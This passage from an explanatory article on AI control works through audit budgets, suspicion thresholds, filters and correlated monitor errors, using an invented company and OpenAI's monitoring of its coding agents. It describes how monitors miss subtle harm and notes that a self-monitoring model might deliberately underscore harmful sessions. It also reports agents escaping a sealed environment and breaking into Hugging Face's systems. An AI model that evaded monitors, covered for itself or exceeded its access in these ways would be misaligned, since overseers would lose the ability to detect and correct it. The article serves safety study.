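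The filter is another model that reads only flagged sessions, similar to the second stage of Anthropic's review. With the filter in place, the company can lower the first threshold until 5% of harmless sessions are flagged, or 5,000 a week. The filter clears 4,000 of them, which leaves 1,000 for the auditors. The lower threshold catches 64% of harmful sessions, and the filter wrongly clears a tenth of those, so 57% of all harmful sessions reach an auditor.

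Cutting the model's work to 20,000 sessions a week lets the auditors read 5% of them, which raises detection to 64%. It also removes most of the opportunities for harm. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the model would produce two harmful sessions a week instead of ten, and the monitor would miss fewer than one on average instead of six.

The other 80,000 sessions still have to be done, and if the old model does them, it needs auditing too. With the audits split evenly between the models, detection would be 52% for the new model and 69% for the old one. If both models do harm at the same rate per session, overall detection would be about 66%, still far better than giving the new model all the sessions.

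The company can also combine remedies. With the better monitor and the filter, 1,000 audits would reach 72% of harmful sessions. With the old monitor and the filter, 3,000 audits would reach 75%. Both figures depend on the filter clearing only 10% of harmful flags no matter how low the first threshold is set, which may not be true.

### When the filter makes the monitor's mistakes

Lowering the first threshold from 2.33 to 1.64 standard deviations flags another 27% of all harmful sessions. The monitor gives these sessions only mildly elevated suspicion scores. If the filter is a similar model, it may underrate them for the same reasons and clear far more than a tenth of them.

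Suppose the filter still clears 10% of the harmful sessions above the old threshold but clears half of those between the two thresholds. Detection is then 47% instead of 57%. If the filter clears all the harmful sessions between the two thresholds, detection is 33%, which is lower than with no filter.

The gain also shrinks if harmless sessions that look odd to the monitor look odd to the filter too. If the filter clears only half of the harmless flags, the first stage can flag no more than 2% of harmless sessions, and detection falls to 43% even if the filter handles harmful sessions as promised. With both problems together, detection is 39%, two percentage points more than before the company bought the filter.

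The company should run the monitor and the filter together on the same planted tests, and look separately at the tests that score between the old threshold and the new one. Measuring the filter on blatant harm would miss the first problem.

### Do capable models make the same mistakes?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, at least when they answer questions or judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this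 Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

More recent models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation estimate rests on 400 comparisons with few errors, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.68.

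The figure is even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The paper puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, even though they face the same surprising outcomes, which make all forecasters wrong together.

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, then:

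effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The first five accounted for 90% of that effective number. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

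The same formula works for suspicion scores if ρ is the correlation between two monitors' scores within each group, harmless and harmful. Averaging the scores of equally good monitors multiplies the separation by the square root of the effective number. For two monitors with a separation of 2 each, the two-curve model gives:

| Correlation between scores | Effective number of monitors | Separation of the average score | Detection with 1,000 audits |
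|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.83 | 69% |
| 0.07 | 1.87 | 2.73 | 66% |
| 0.56 | 1.28 | 2.26 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 37% |

The two middle values come from Hossain and colleagues. The 0.07 is the average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The study measured right and wrong verdicts, and suspicion scores may be more or less strongly correlated, so the table only shows how much the correlation can matter.

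A low correlation also does not make a weak monitor as useful as a strong one. In one test, adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the eleven models did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

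None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same deliberate harm, but the company can measure this with its planted tests. If each monitor misses 63 tests out of 100 and their misses are independent, both should miss about 40 of them. If both miss 60, the second monitor catches only three tests that the first missed. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on agreement.

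### A stronger monitor or a more trusted one

A stronger untrusted model may need a better monitor, one that can follow more difficult work. But the strongest monitor available is often the untrusted model itself or a closely related model, which might deliberately give harmful sessions low scores.

An honest monitor can also be biased. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this effect to judges marking a mistake as correct when they would make it themselves. A monitor from the untrusted model's own family may therefore miss the same mistakes as that model. This matters less for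 deliberate harm, unless both models also share an idea of what looks normal.

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most powerful models, to review 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, including their written reasoning. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that over five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many came from staff who deliberately provoked bad behaviour to test the system. No real session reached the highest severity level.

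A researcher who worked on the system agreed that a model might cover up for itself and that OpenAI had to watch for this. The researcher still favoured using the most powerful models as monitors for now, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was mainly models trying too hard to complete the task. A model that cuts corners to finish a job has no obvious reason to protect another model that does the same. Other monitors, including older models, also check every session, so OpenAI does not rely on the newest model alone.

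If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, OpenAI had at most one such alert per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, the invented company would have ten flags a week. With a separation of 3, a threshold this strict would detect only 24% of harmful sessions, and detecting 75% would require a separation of about 4.4. OpenAI's alerts went through severity ratings and weren't simply the highest-scoring sessions, so its detection rate could be much higher than 24%. The low number of alerts could mean either that the monitor is very good or that it misses a lot.

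The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported on their own. This is reassuring about harm that people notice, but it does not measure how much harm the monitor misses. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful sessions are obvious and 40 are subtle, and the monitor flags all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If employees report ten of the obvious ones, the monitor will have flagged every reported session while missing 40% of the harmful sessions. Employee reports would give a fair estimate of the monitor's detection rate only if employees were as likely to report the sessions it misses as the ones it catches. Tarre notes that OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real work.

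The invented company can use both monitors without averaging their scores. Suppose it audits the 800 sessions that the stronger monitor ranks highest and the 200 that its old monitor ranks highest. If the separation is 2.5 for the stronger monitor and 2 for the old one, the stronger monitor's 800 audits alone cover 54% of harmful sessions, three percentage points fewer than if it had all 1,000. If the stronger monitor were hiding harm, the old one's 200 audits would still cover 19%. The company can give the old monitor more audits if it has less reason to trust the stronger one.

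By October 2026, OpenAI had moved to a layered system, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes as four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer consists of small classifiers that read the model's internal activity rather than its text, so they may catch some problems that a language model reviewing the text would miss. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes these classifiers to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity they do not flag, which works like the invented company's random audits, except that a model reads the sample. Internal coding traffic skips this layer and goes straight to a reviewing model.

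OpenAI tested the new system on a recording of the July 2026 incident, in which its agents escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result comes from one incident that OpenAI already knew about. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. It also notes that the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had no such monitor running, so a stronger or more trusted monitor would not have helped unless it also covered those evaluations.

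### When to stop

A company may find that no budget it can afford reaches the required detection rate. It can calculate this before hiring anyone. Let *b* be the largest share of sessions it can afford to audit and *D* the detection rate it needs. Then:

separation needed = Φ⁻¹(1 − *b*) + Φ⁻¹(*D*)

| Most audits the company can afford, per 100,000 sessions | Separation needed for 60% detection | For 75% | For 90% |
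|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 3.61 |
| 3,000 | 2.13 | 2.56 | 3.16 |
| 5,000 | 1.90 | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.53 | 1.96 | 2.56 |

The planted tests put the new model's separation between about 1.7 and 2.3. If the company needs 75% detection and can do at most 3,000 audits, even a separation of 2.3 is too low. It must then find out whether adding a filter, improving the monitor or giving the model less work would make both possible, and it should measure the whole combination on new planted tests.

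With 100 such tests and a requirement of 75%, a workable rule would be:

- 84 or more detections: widen the model's access, because the true rate is very probably above 75%
- 65 or fewer: stop, because it is very probably below 75%
- 66 to 83: keep access limited and run more tests

If the true detection rate is exactly 75%, the test result will usually fall in the middle range, so the company should aim for a monitor that comfortably exceeds the requirement. It should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because a company that keeps adjusting the threshold and repeating the tests will eventually get 84 detections by luck.

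In some cases, the company should stop, however large its audit budget is. If it needs to find 75% of all harm but its auditors recognise only 60% of the harm they read, it would fall short even if they read every session. If one missed session could do intolerable damage, a detection rate of 90% is too low, and an audit may come after the damage anyway. If nobody at the company can build planted tests as sophisticated as what the new model could do, a good result on easier tests does not meet the requirement.

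The company can then restrict the new model to tasks where it has measured a high enough detection rate, or have a person approve the model's work before it takes effect. Approval prevents some harm that an audit would find too late, but it is slow and helps only if the approver can recognise the harm. For other tasks, the company can keep the old model or wait for a better monitor.

Waiting can be expensive, but OpenAI has chosen to wait more than once. After the Hugging Face incident, it held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher safety and security requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well. Similarly, when a single alert has the highest priority, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The invented company could apply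 this default to the whole model and keep access limited until it can show that detection is high enough.
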